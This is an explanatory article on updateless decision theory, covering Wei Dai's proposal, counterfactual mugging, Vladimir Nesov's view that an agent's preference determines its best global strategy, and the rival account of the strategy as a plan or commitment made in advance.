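# Updateless decision theory: a global strategy defined by preference, not computed in advance

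## Updateless decision theory and the problem it answers

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai proposed in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong. Decision theory studies which option an agent should take, given what it wants and believes. On most accounts, the agent first revises its beliefs to fit what it has observed, then takes the act that looks best by the revised beliefs. An agent that follows UDT skips this revision. It looks for the rule of behaviour that does best across every situation it might have been in, giving each situation the weight it had before any observation, and then does what that rule prescribes for its actual situation.

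This usually makes no difference to what the agent does. It matters when the outcome in one situation depends on what the agent would have done in another, which can happen when somebody predicts the agent and acts on the prediction.

### Strategies, priors and updating

Suppose an agent looks at the sky and then leaves the house with or without an umbrella. Its observation is either clouds or clear sky, and its action is either taking the umbrella or leaving it. A strategy, which many authors call a "policy", is a rule that assigns one action to every observation the agent might receive. With two possible observations and two possible actions, there are four strategies.

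The agent does not know whether it will rain. Its prior is the set of weights it gives to the possible worlds before it looks up: say 0.30 for cloudy and wet, 0.20 for cloudy and dry, 0.05 for clear and wet, 0.45 for clear and dry. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. Let carrying the umbrella be worth 7 in any weather, walking dry without it 10, and getting soaked 0. The expected utility of a strategy is then its average utility over the worlds, weighted by the prior:

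EU(s) = Σ P(w) × U(w, s)

The sum runs over the worlds w, P(w) is the prior weight of w, and U(w, s) is the utility of what happens in w if the agent follows strategy s.

| Strategy | Under clouds | Under clear sky | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take it | take | take | 7.0 |
| Take it only under clouds | take | leave | 8.0 |
| Take it only under clear sky | leave | take | 5.5 |
| Never take it | leave | leave | 6.5 |

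The more familiar method is updating. When the agent sees clouds, it discards the two clear-sky worlds and rescales the remaining weights to add up to one, which gives rain a probability of 0.6. Taking the umbrella is then worth 7 and leaving it 4, so the agent takes it. If the agent had seen clear sky, rain would have had probability 0.1, and leaving the umbrella (worth 9) would have been better than taking it. The agent therefore follows the second strategy in the table without comparing all four.

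The two methods agree here because what happens under a cloudy sky depends only on the agent's response to clouds. The sum therefore splits into a cloudy part and a clear part, which the agent can maximize separately. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), by the LessWrong contributor AlephNeil, explains that the ordinary recipe still works when the agent moves several times, provided that it forgets nothing and that everything apart from its own moves is chance. The recipe can fail when the world contains what AlephNeil called "telepathic robots", mechanical parts of the environment whose behaviour depends on the agent's strategy for some observation, even if the agent never makes that observation.

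### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example of such a world is *Counterfactual Mugging*, a problem that Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong. Dai then rewrote it as a short computer program, because he had posed his question for an artificial agent. He asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and a string that records all its memories and sensory data, and to choose an output. Running the code can't answer the question, because the question is what the code should be. Dai models a possible world as a program that calls the agent's decision algorithm as a subroutine. The agent has preferences about how these world programs run, and it affects them through what it returns when they call it.

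In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. Omega, a perfectly honest and highly capable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for the $100. On tails, Omega predicts what the agent would have done on heads and gives it $10,000 if it would have paid. (Dai swapped heads and tails from Nesov's version.) Utility is the agent's final balance in dollars, and we assume for now that Omega predicts without error.

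| Response to heads | Balance on heads | Balance on tails | Expected, before updating | Expected, after seeing heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 | $0 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Before updating, paying has an expected value $4,950 higher than refusing, the same margin that Nesov computed for his version. After the agent has seen heads and discarded the tails world, refusing is better by $100. The conflict can arise even if Omega is fallible. If Omega predicts correctly with probability p, whether the agent would pay or refuse, paying has the higher prior expectation when p exceeds 0.505.

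Nesov's agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed, so it cannot commit to paying in advance. If it had known earlier, it could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega, which would have made paying cheaper than refusing. It will also never meet Omega again, so it cannot treat the $100 as an investment in its reputation.

Both of the leading academic theories recommend refusal at that point, but they evaluate acts differently, as Soares and Fallenstein explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). Under evidential decision theory, an agent ranks each act by its expected utility given that the agent performs it, treating the act as evidence about the rest of the world. Under causal decision theory, an agent ranks each act by what it would bring about, which the agent models by setting the act directly and holding fixed everything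 the act does not affect. The two theories can recommend different acts when an agent plays a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. An evidential agent can cooperate, since its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate, while a causal agent defects because its choice has no effect on the copy's.

When the coin lands heads, the difference between evidential and causal decision theory does not help. An evidential agent may well regard its own paying as strong evidence that Omega would have predicted payment, but after heads that prediction does not affect how much money it receives. A causal agent finds that paying only loses it $100. Both agents exclude the tails world before they compare acts, even though paying is beneficial only in that world.

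Both agents would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. Preferring to commit early to something other than what one would choose in the moment is called dynamic inconsistency, and the LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* presents it as the fault that UDT is meant to repair. If Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent, then before the scan a causal agent will commit to paying, because the commitment affects what the scan finds. After the scan but before the agents learn how the coin landed, the causal agent will refuse, while an evidential agent will still agree. Once they learn the result, both refuse. The entry notes an exception under either theory, which is that an agent can have a reason to pay if it takes seriously the possibility of being the simulated copy inside Omega's prediction, since its answer might then be the one that earns the $10,000.

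One commenter under Nesov's post objected that the coin had already fallen, that handing over $100 now could not raise the chance of receiving $10,000, and that nothing in the story repeats. All of this is true, and Nesov had said so himself. Another commenter replied with the opposite visit, in which Omega reports that it would have handed over $10,000 had it not predicted a refusal. Anyone in that position would wish to be the sort of agent that pays, and being that sort of agent means paying when asked. The agent that sees heads still gains nothing by paying and ends up $100 poorer. But the first commenter is asking which act is best given heads, while the second is asking which response to heads is best to have. A defender of UDT holds that the answer to the second question should guide action.

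The same problem can arise without a superhuman predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contains an equivalent card game, in which Alice sees whether her card is high or low and can show it to Bob. She loses more money the more confident Bob is that her card is high. If she always shows low cards, Bob needs only some grasp of how she plays to infer that a hidden card is high, and her expected loss is 50 cents. If she keeps every card hidden, her expected loss is 25 cents. To follow the better strategy, she has to hide a low card even when showing it would save her money.

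### What "updateless" means

An updateless agent still acts on what it observes. The name can suggest that the agent fixes its behaviour once and then ignores whatever it learns, a misreading that came up in the discussion of Nesov's problem. A strategy assigns an action to each observation, so an agent that sees heads performs the action assigned to heads. In the umbrella example, the best strategy by the prior has the agent act differently under different skies. The observation determines which of the strategy's actions the agent carries out, but it doesn't change how much each world counts when the agent judges which strategy is best.

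The word "updateless" also leaves open whether a theory reasons evidentially or causally. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives every theory that updates an updateless counterpart, so there is both an updateless evidential and an updateless causal decision theory. Similarly, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) defines updatelessness as a property of the question one puts to a causal model. Dai's own theory leans to the evidential side, according to the LessWrong wiki.

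Whether UDT recommends paying Omega depends on the prior. Another comment on Nesov's post introduced "No-mega", a being that gives $10,000 to exactly those agents that would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability q and otherwise play Omega's game. At Nesov's stakes, an agent disposed to pay Omega expects 4,950 × (1 − q) dollars and an agent disposed to refuse expects 10,000 × q, so paying is the better disposition only while q is below about 0.33. UDT therefore implies paying only under a prior that gives enough weight to beings that reward payment compared with beings that punish it.

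Dai used an urn example to answer the worry that an agent which never updates will be hopeless at ordinary prediction. The urn holds five red and five white balls, and someone draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent, which knows the colours drawn so far, states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for the draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The agent aims to maximise its average total score over all 10! (about 3.6 million) orders in which the balls can be drawn.

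Consider its response after a single red ball. Half of the orders begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is red too. If the agent answers r, this response contributes

½ × [4/9 × log r + 5/9 × log(1 − r)]

to its average score. The orders that begin with white contribute nothing here, because in those worlds nobody ever asks the agent what it expects after a red ball. The expression is greatest at r = 4/9, which is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, just what Bayesian updating gives. The factor of ½ is the prior weight of the worlds in which the question comes up. An agent that updates would rescale it to 1, but since it multiplies both terms alike, the best r is the same either way. Dai added that one could find nearly the same answers by brute force, generating random tables of predictions and keeping whichever scored best on average, with no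 use of Bayes' rule at any stage.

An agent that follows the best strategy behaves like a good Bayesian whenever its responses affect only the worlds in which it gives them. This condition fails in counterfactual mugging, because the agent's response when the coin lands heads also determines what happens when it lands tails.

### How the theory arose

The main steps took less than a year, according to the dates in *Timeline of decision theory*, a chronology that Issa Rice started. Nesov posted counterfactual mugging in March 2009, and Dai's post followed in August. Dai did not yet use the name "updateless". He presented the post as an attempt to combine ideas from the forum, since he saw little hope that Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, would soon publish his own theory. Under that theory, timeless decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of the abstract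 computation it carries out, wherever that computation runs, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. Yudkowsky's paper on it appeared in 2010. In February of that year, Dai revised UDT so that the agent selects a whole strategy, not just a response to its current observation.

In Nesov's problem, the agent's past self had never heard of the game and committed to nothing, so it is hard to explain UDT there as people often do, as doing what one's past self would have committed to. *Embedded Agency* says that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations. The later self can't survey them any better. An instance of the agent is the agent in one situation, with one observation. The instance that sees heads has $100 and is asked for it, while the $10,000 that would justify paying is in a world where that instance is not. This leaves the question of what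 determines the best strategy if it spans situations that no single instance sees together.

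## Nesov's view: preference settles the strategy

Vladimir Nesov's answer is that the agent's preference, meaning its ranking of the ways the possible worlds might go, determines the best strategy. Given that ranking and what each strategy leads to, some strategy is best, whether or not anybody works out which one. Nesov put the view this way in 2009, while defending one of his phrases against Eliezer Yudkowsky.

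### The dispute over "offstage" coordination

Nesov, Yudkowsky and Dai were trying to work out how timeless decision theory related to Dai's proposal. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky had outlined an agent that draws a causal graph, with nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations, and works out what would follow from each possible value of the node for its own decision. Instead of a graph, Dai's agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine", an unspecified component that forms beliefs about the consequences of each possible output. Yudkowsky suggested splitting this component into two parts. One would invent a causal graph, a step he admitted was "still magic". The other would update the graph on the supposition that the agent's output is Y, using a method the computer scientist Judea Pearl had already supplied.

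Nesov agreed, and added that one can regard the agent's instances at different times as separate decision-makers with a common agenda, the "global strategy". They coordinate it "off-stage", and each then carries it out in whatever situation it meets. He thought timeless decision theory described this coordination more naturally, though exactly how it happens "remains magic".

Yudkowsky replied that this was why he considered Dai's version such an improvement on Nesov's. Offstage coordination needs a base theory, a privileged vantage point and, as Nesov had just said, magic. The first two would be a problem because instances that agree on a strategy before they act need some method for choosing it, and that method is then the real decision theory. They also need a time and place at which to choose, and a reason why a choice made there should bind an agent somewhere else. In another thread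 Yudkowsky praised Dai's agent for making the correct decision locally, without having to fix a strategy once and for all.

Nesov said he still didn't understand the emphasis. The global solution he meant had more to do with how one defines preference than with what the agents compute or do. One can call the abstract concept of a global strategy "offstage", but no computation or coordination happens there. Instances generally don't compute the complete strategy locally either. They compute approximations, which often make it impossible to carry out the globally best solution.

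He had used "magic" more narrowly, to mean the mechanism that determines how, and to what extent, different agents are running the same algorithm. He assigned that question to timeless decision theory, because UDT generally deals with different possible states of one agent. He added that neither theory solves the bargaining problem of how agents with different aims should divide the gains from cooperating. The problem is outside UDT's domain, and timeless decision theory assumes the relevant facts in its causal graphs.

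Yudkowsky's reading of the first remark seems fair, since instances that coordinate a strategy and then implement it sound as if they agreed on it beforehand. After Nesov's reply, both agree that decisions happen locally. Nesov's remaining claim is that a strategy can serve as the standard for local decisions even if no one chose it earlier. That claim needs a definition of the standard that doesn't reintroduce the vantage point.

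### From a ranking of histories to a best strategy

Dai's model contains what the definition needs. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the decision algorithm S comes with a list of world programs, ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩. Running P1 produces an execution history E1, a complete record of what happens in that world, and likewise for the others. The agent's preference is a utility function on the whole list (Dai's word is "vector") of histories:

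U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩)

Now put a particular strategy s wherever the programs call S, and let them run. The outcome is a single list, E(s) = ⟨E1(s), E2(s), E3(s), …⟩. A different strategy s′ gives E(s′). The ranking of lists is therefore also a ranking of strategies:

s is at least as good as s′ exactly when U(E(s)) ≥ U(E(s′))

With finitely many observations and actions, there are finitely many strategies, so at least one is as good as any other by the agent's preference, though several may tie. The definition doesn't refer to when a strategy is chosen or which instance of the agent chooses it. Nesov once compared a related claim, about the preference implied by an agent's design, to the way the factorial of 72734 follows from the code of the factorial function. A few lines of code determine all of that number's roughly 322,000 digits, even if nobody runs the code.

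Computation comes in when the agent has to act, because it doesn't have E(s) in front of it. For each output Y that it might return, Dai's agent forms a probability distribution P_Y over lists of histories, and it returns the output that maximizes

Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩)

The mathematical intuition subroutine produces P_Y, the agent's estimate of something that the programs and its own output already determine. Dai described expected utility here as a placeholder until there was a proper treatment of mathematical uncertainty. Nesov's "approximations" belong at this step, where an agent with the right preference can still misjudge which output serves it.

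In the simplest case, the agent's attitude to what happens in one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others. U then splits into a weight for each program and a utility for each history, which recovers the prior and the expected-utility formula of the umbrella example. Dai also allowed preferences that don't split this way. For example, an agent that ranks lists by their worst entry will refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, because its worst balance is $100 if it refuses and $0 if it pays. It doesn't need to know the probability of tails to decide this.

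For an agent that does use weights, let w be the weight of the tails world. A payer has $10,100 on tails, so paying is worth 10,100 × w. Refusing is worth 100, so paying is better only if w is above 1/101.

| Weight of tails | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $5,050 | $100 | Pay |
| 1/10 | $1,010 | $100 | Pay |
| 1/50 | $202 | $100 | Pay |
| 1/101 | $100 | $100 | Either |
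| 1/200 | $50.50 | $100 | Refuse |
| 0 | $0 | $100 | Refuse |

The bottom row describes an agent that has seen heads and discarded the tails world. On Nesov's view, this agent has exchanged its preference for a different one, under which a different strategy is best. In the discussion of his post *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), he held that preference doesn't change, and that a formal agent learns nothing new about its preference by observation, apart from working out more of what it implies. He described the agent as "unconditionally making a single conditional choice". Observations affect how the agent's plans play out and which plans it should prepare first, but they don't supply new criteria for deciding.

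The weights in the table combine how probable the agent thinks a world is with how much it cares about what happens there, which people usually keep separate. An agent might give tails a weight of 1/200 because it suspects that the coin is loaded, or because it cares very little about what happens in tails worlds. Either way, the ranking and the best strategy are the same. This didn't trouble Nesov, who treated a prior and a utility function together as one way of representing preference. Someone who thinks that there is a correct prior, whatever the agent cares about, will feel that he has moved the question of which prior is correct into preference without answering it.

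### How the instances act together

Even when preference defines the best strategy, the agent still has to work out how to follow it. The instance that sees heads receives no message from the tails world, so it has to work out for itself that it should pay. It can do this because it has the preference and a description of both world programs. It searches the programs for every point where its response to heads makes a difference, and finds the line that takes away $100 and Omega's prediction on tails. It then weighs the two effects together.

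Dai's agent can ignore a world program that never calls it with the current input and is logically independent of its output. Two computations are logically dependent when the output of one bears on the output of the other without any causal contact. A simple example is two copies of a program on machines that have never exchanged a signal. In counterfactual mugging, Dai's agent has to consider the tails world, because Omega's prediction there depends logically on what the agent does on heads.

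Nesov described the general case, with many instances, as a loop. Each instance looks for the decision that best serves the preference given what the others will decide, and the others do the same. They can coordinate only through their shared algorithm and the logical dependencies between their states of knowledge. One instance's mistake can therefore change what is best for the rest. Nesov also expected each instance to leave the next in a state of knowledge that makes most of the answer explicit, so that the later instance has only a small adjustment to compute.

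He added that, at this point, it hardly seems to matter that the decisions belong to one agent, since the more general problem is cooperation between any agents, and even between processes that aren't quite agents. This is in tension with his answer to Yudkowsky, which left it to timeless decision theory to determine how far different agents run the same algorithm. If only logical dependence connects a single agent's instances, UDT also needs an account of that dependence.

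Dai was uneasy that Nesov and Yudkowsky talked confidently about agents using logical dependence when nobody knew how to assign a probability even to a simple unresolved mathematical statement such as P = NP. He also could not see how to represent the correlation between two agents unless they were identical or easy to prove equivalent. Yudkowsky answered that people reason about such correlations all the time, apparently to good effect. He conceded that he had no good formal theory and had only added a few simple logical inferences to causal graphs.

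In Dai's example of the difficulty, two similar but not identical agents play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, and the second player sees the first player's move. If the second player doesn't update on that move, it can still treat the two decisions as correlated. But if it has enough computing power to simulate the first player exactly, then once it has computed the move, it has no uncertainty left and so no correlation to use, and it defects. The first player expects this and also defects.

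Nesov asked why the second player would provoke mutual defection when it could prove general facts about the other program without simulating it. Dai replied that, in his formulation, the agent has no choice, because the mathematical intuition subroutine determines whether to simulate and the agent does not optimize that subroutine. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but they fail to reach it because of how one of them calculates. When Nesov suggested treating logical uncertainty as another part of preference, over mathematical structures, Dai said he didn't understand this yet.

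### Reconstructing the dependence

In his posts of the following year, Nesov tries to explain what it means for an agent to control something through logical dependence. His running example in *Controlling Constant Programs* is Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would also take a second box holding $1,000. Nesov writes the problem as a program, world(), that takes no inputs and returns the agent's winnings. A program without inputs has only one possible output, which its code determines, so it is not obvious what is left for the agent to control.

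His answer starts from what the agent doesn't know. It usually can't work out the output of world() directly, but there are some statements whose truth it can settle as it likes, namely statements about its own decision. It therefore searches for proofs of conditional statements, which Nesov called "moral arguments":

- if agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000
- if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000

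Here 1 stands for taking only the closed box and 2 for taking both. When its time is up, the agent performs the action with the best proven outcome, so it takes one box. The second statement is then true only because its first half is false.

The agent must not learn its own decision too early. Suppose it proved that it would take both boxes while it still had time to change its mind. Anything follows from a false premise, so it could also prove that taking one box would yield an enormous sum. It would then take one box, contradicting what it had proved. Not knowing its decision keeps the imagined consequences of each action coherent while the agent deliberates.

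In a second version of the program, the predictor runs agent2(), which always gives the same answer as agent() but has different code. An analyst who counts only the explicit call to agent() as a variable will treat the prediction as fixed and conclude, wrongly in Nesov's view, that the agent controls only its own action. Nesov wrote, "A priori, the agent is nowhere and everywhere", and concluded that a decision problem shouldn't list the places where the agent has influence. The agent has to reconstruct those places from its own definition and the definition of the world.

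He called this ambient control. The LessWrong entry on *ambient decision theory* describes the resulting theory as a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic, a standard formal system for proofs, in place of Dai's mathematical intuition. Nesov credited Dai with the first scheme in which an agent infers such dependences for itself, and Vladimir Slepnev with the first explicit algorithm, which used proofs to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

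The sequel, *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010), drops the requirement that the world be a program. The agent reasons in a formal theory, such as one for arithmetic or sets. Nesov adds definitions of two constants, A for the actual action and U for the actual utility, and calls the definition of U the agent's preference. Textbook decision theory starts with a function from actions to utilities, but Nesov's agent has to derive one. It looks for a function F for which it can prove that F(A) = U and can prove a definite value F(X) for every possible action X. If the action is a rule that takes observations as inputs, an extension Nesov had suggested, then F ranks whole strategies.

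Two such functions must agree on every possible action. If F and G gave different values for X, the agent could prove that choosing X would make U equal to two different numbers, which is a contradiction. The post also distinguishes what is provable in the theory from what the agent proves before it has to act. This makes fairly precise the 2009 claim that the definitions determine the ranking while the agent only approximates it.

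However, the agent's program is a definite computation, so the full theory can prove which action the agent takes, and from this that any other action would bring any utility whatsoever. F stays unique because the agent stops before it reaches those proofs. In this model, the value of an action not taken therefore depends on the limits of one particular reasoner, unlike the factorial of 72734. Nesov acknowledged that he hadn't formalized the condition that the agent still has time left, and listed this among his open problems. Dai's world programs avoid the difficulty where they call the agent directly, since one can substitute another strategy and run them. Substitution doesn't help with a predictor like agent2(), whose code is different.

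Nesov's later remarks on contracts deal with agents too big to analyse each other in such detail. By a contract he means a small computation that several parties each allow some influence over what they do. It determines how each party should act in each situation, and because it is the same computation everywhere, it can choose its responses updatelessly across all the situations in which someone consults it. His everyday examples are laws, social norms and moral principles. Each governs a narrow part of many people's behaviour in the same way, much as UDT coordinates one agent across its possible situations.

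A sceptical reader asked how one could know that a "giant messy agent" in some unreachable region would keep its side of the contract, and suggested that any small agent it set up would be downstream of the large one. Nesov replied that 23 + 17 is 40 no matter who computes it or why. A party's reasons for running a contract determine whether the contract influences that party, but not what the contract prescribes. This answers the point about being downstream, but it doesn't show how many others are following the contract. Nesov thought the contract itself would have to estimate that, without using the facts of any one party's situation. He also saw a practical difficulty in that the contract has to reason about the possible situations in enough detail to be useful, and the parties have to be able to follow that reasoning to learn what the contract prescribes.

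### Whether the view is empty

In 2009 Nesov called UDT, understood as the choice of a whole strategy, "a rather vacuous statement". It is reflectively consistent more or less by definition, which means that the agent has no reason to want a different decision procedure. But it gives little information about what the preference is like or how to find the strategy.

Any behaviour is best under some ranking. An agent that refuses Omega may give tails a weight below 1/101, or it may judge strategies by their outcome in the worst world. An agent that pays only on Tuesdays is following the best strategy if it ranks the resulting list of histories above all others. So telling an agent to follow the strategy its preference ranks first rules out no behaviour unless something other than its behaviour determines the preference.

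Nesov and Yudkowsky argued over a version of this in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Their example was an AI that starts out with causal decision theory and can rewrite itself. Yudkowsky said that if this agent considered future Newcomb problems at 7 a.m., it would switch to his timeless decision theory for every case in which the predictor examines its code after 7. It would change nothing for earlier examinations, since it can no longer affect them. Nesov proposed regarding the rewritten agent as having a flawless decision procedure but a distorted preference. For example, it would prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000 in Newcomb problems set before a certain midnight, and otherwise behave normally.

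Yudkowsky thought this was a step backward. An agent using timeless decision theory consistently gets the million. The causal agent gets a million in some cases and a thousand in others, so a "preference" that fits its conduct must depend on the exact details of the path, including the decision algorithm itself. He found it simpler to say the causal agent is losing. Insisting that it wins by its own peculiar standards makes "preference" and "win" so loose that they would apply to ripples in a pond.

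Nesov answered that he was ascribing the odd preference to the rewritten agent and using it to define the original agent's preference. He wanted a notion of preference that would also cover things without a tidy decision procedure, especially humans. People's actions are weak evidence of what they prefer, but anyone who wants to build a machine that acts on human preference has to attribute a preference to them. Yudkowsky replied that if you regard people as sane maximizers with crazy preferences, you will extract crazy preferences.

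Nesov said he didn't mean this. He used the factorial to explain that the preference follows from the agent's algorithm without being part of it. Humanity's preference would be the preference of the AI that people would write if the writing process were ideal according to that same preference. He meant this as a fixed point, a solution that satisfies its own definition, and not as a forecast of the AI that people are most likely to write. He admitted he couldn't yet formalize the step.

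Yudkowsky's objection seems decisive against anyone who infers an agent's preference directly from its behaviour. Nesov can't do that in any case. If an agent's preference were whatever made its conduct best, its conduct would always be best, and it would be false that real decisions often put the best strategy out of reach. He needs a standard that the agent can fail to meet. Dai's algorithm has one because its designer specifies the utility function. Nesov had outlined what a definition of preference should achieve for a human being, or for a causal agent before it rewrites itself, but he had no definition.

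Once the preference is given, the view implies that an agent that weighs heads and tails equally but refuses Omega after seeing heads is making a mistake. Both causal and evidential decision theorists would deny that this is a mistake.

### Whether the preference must take expected-utility form

Requiring the preference to have expected-utility form, in which utilities are multiplied by weights and added, might narrow things down. The usual argument for this form relies on the independence axiom. If an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B, mixing each with the same chance of a third lottery, C, should not change that preference.

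Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, argued in a later discussion that updateless agents have no good reason to accept the axiom. Suppose a coin leads to C on tails and to a choice between A and B on heads. If an agent has seen heads and no longer cares about the tails world, it is only choosing between A and B, so it seems inconsistent for C to make a difference. Garrabrant said every argument for utility he knew of assumes the agent stops caring in this way. An updateless agent still cares about the tails world, so C may legitimately affect how it ranks A and B.

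One reader offered counterfactual mugging as a case in which independence fails. Keeping the money is better than handing it over when the two are compared alone, but handing it over is better once the tails world is mixed in. A defender of the axiom might doubt that this is a real violation, because the tails world pays $10,000 in one mixture and nothing in the other, so the two mixtures do not share a third lottery. Expected utility over whole strategies handles the problem, as the table of weights shows. Garrabrant concluded only that rational agents may have utility functions, not that they must. His view would permit the agent that ranks lists by their worst entry, which the independence axiom would exclude.

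Nesov doubted the requirement for a different reason. Coherence is a relation between several decisions, and an updateless agent makes only one, the choice of a strategy. Asking whether that choice is coherent means asking what the agent would choose in a situation it never faces, where most strategies suddenly become unavailable after its preference is settled and it updates on the ones that remain.

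Unlike Garrabrant, he did not conclude that expected utility is a mistake. It seemed to him that any decision theory should include some principle of coherence, though he couldn't yet specify what kind, and he considered its absence from pure updatelessness a flaw. But if he and Garrabrant are right that the standard arguments don't apply to an updateless agent, those arguments can't help answer the charge that the theory is vacuous either. Any ranking of lists of histories would then be admissible, and the choice among rankings would have to rest on something outside the theory.

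## The alternative: a plan or commitment made in advance

A more familiar explanation is that an agent should pay Omega because it is keeping a commitment. People often carry out earlier decisions that have become unpleasant, and they are usually better off for being able to. On this view, the global strategy is a plan made in advance. The instance that sees heads pays its $100 because the plan requires it, whatever weight its preference now gives to tails.

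### The case for commitment

Elias Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, presents this view with two examples. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a traveller without money is dying of thirst in the desert. Omega will drive the traveller to a city only if it predicts that the traveller will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once in the city, the traveller gains nothing by paying, but someone who would refuse at that point never gets there. In the second, Omega threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless the victim pays $100. Omega loses a little by making the threat, so it threatens only people it expects to pay. A person who has firmly committed to refusing keeps both the secret and the money.

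In both examples, by ordinary reasoning, the agent should commit in advance. In counterfactual mugging, causal and evidential agents would also commit to paying if they could do so before the prediction and the toss. This doesn't require them to care about a world they know to be unreal, because at that point the coin could still land either way.

The view also needs no new account of preference. The agent's desires and beliefs when it made the plan are facts about the agent, and its later conduct can fall short of them. The charge of emptiness against Nesov therefore applies less strongly here, or at least no more strongly than it does to any theory that starts from an agent's beliefs and desires.

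A plan made "in advance" could be a stored plan, which the agent actually worked out and remembered, or a hypothetical plan, which it would have made if somebody had asked it earlier. Nesov's global strategy is an optimum that preference determines even if nobody ever computes it, so it is neither kind of plan. The everyday argument for commitment is about stored plans, and the agent in Nesov's problem doesn't have one.

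### Plans that somebody makes

The statistician Leonard Savage laid down the principles of Bayesian decision theory and built it on the idea of planning ahead. His son recalls in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) that Savage summed up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap" and the opposing approach with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Taken to its limit, looking before leaping means considering every course one's life might take and choosing a single plan for all of them.

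Savage considered it "utterly beyond our power" to plan even a picnic or a game of chess in this way. Even a simple problem can have too many strategies to consider individually. Suppose a person receives ten yes-or-no observations, one after another, and makes a yes-or-no choice after each. There are 2,046 different sequences of observations after which the person might have to choose, and so 2^2046 strategies, a number with 616 digits.

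Savage therefore restricted his theory to what he called small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains that in a small world it is always feasible to look before one leaps. Binmore (2017) reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage called applying the theory anywhere else "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". Stored plans can be useful, but they can't cover every situation an ordinary agent might meet.

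Within a small world, there is still the question of why an agent should follow its plan once it would rather do something else. The philosopher Edward McClennen and the economist Mark Machina both defended following it, an approach known as resolute choice. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, sets it out as a procedure:

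1. List all the strategies available in the decision problem.
2. For each one, calculate the probabilities of the possible outcomes.
3. Choose the strategy with the best probabilities.
4. Follow it throughout.

Machina's own example, which Wakker retells, is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either to have it, but she thinks it fairer to toss a coin than to pick one herself. She announces that Abigail will get the treat on heads and Benjamin on tails. The coin lands heads, and Benjamin points out that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, so she ought to toss again. The mother gives it to Abigail anyway. She has already been fair, because Benjamin would have had the treat on tails, and that still matters to her even though tails didn't happen.

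Her reasoning resembles an updateless agent's, but no predictor is involved and she has made her plan aloud. Theorists disagreed about whether a person can keep to such a plan unaided. In 1956 the economist Robert Strotz suggested that, in cases without uncertainty, a person would need some device to force their later self to comply. Machina and McClennen argued that a rational agent can keep to the plan without one.

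Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys the arguments on McClennen's side. Some philosophers argue that it is rational not to reconsider a plan. Others identify the most beneficial way of deliberating, then argue that it is rational to act as it recommends, even against one's present preferences. Only the second argument could help in Nesov's problem, because the agent there has made no plan to reconsider.

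In Wakker's main example, an agent's plan loses one of its options. A fair coin determines which of two choices the agent gets. On heads, it can choose an even chance of $112 or nothing, an even chance of $100 or nothing, or $40 for certain. On tails, it can choose the $100 gamble or $40 for certain. Like many people, the agent favors certainty in a way that violates the independence axiom. Wakker ranked the agent's strategies with a formula that psychologists had fitted to people's choices.

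| Choice on heads | Choice on tails | Value of the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| $112 gamble | $100 gamble | 26.0 |
| $40 | $40 | 25.7 |
| $112 gamble | $40 | 25.6 |
| $100 gamble | $100 gamble | 24.2 |
| $100 gamble | $40 | 23.9 |
| $40 | $100 gamble | 23.9 |

The best strategy is to gamble whether the coin lands heads or tails. Suppose the $112 gamble is then removed and the coin lands heads. If the agent keeps the original plan's choice for tails, it compares strategies worth 24.2 and 23.9 and takes the $100 gamble. If it instead chooses the best remaining strategy, worth 25.7, it takes the $40. In both cases, the agent never carries out its choice for tails, because the coin landed heads.

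Wakker argued that the agent should reconsider, because the gamble on tails was part of a plan that relied on an option that no longer exists. In his view, the plan alone doesn't bind the agent to gamble on tails, but a separate commitment would, and the agent should then take the gamble on heads too.

### Plans that somebody would have made

Most philosophers who discuss commitment assume that some agents can bind themselves and others can't. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) asked how much this difference should matter. He was responding to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who had defended standard decision theory against cases in which it leads to predictable disaster.

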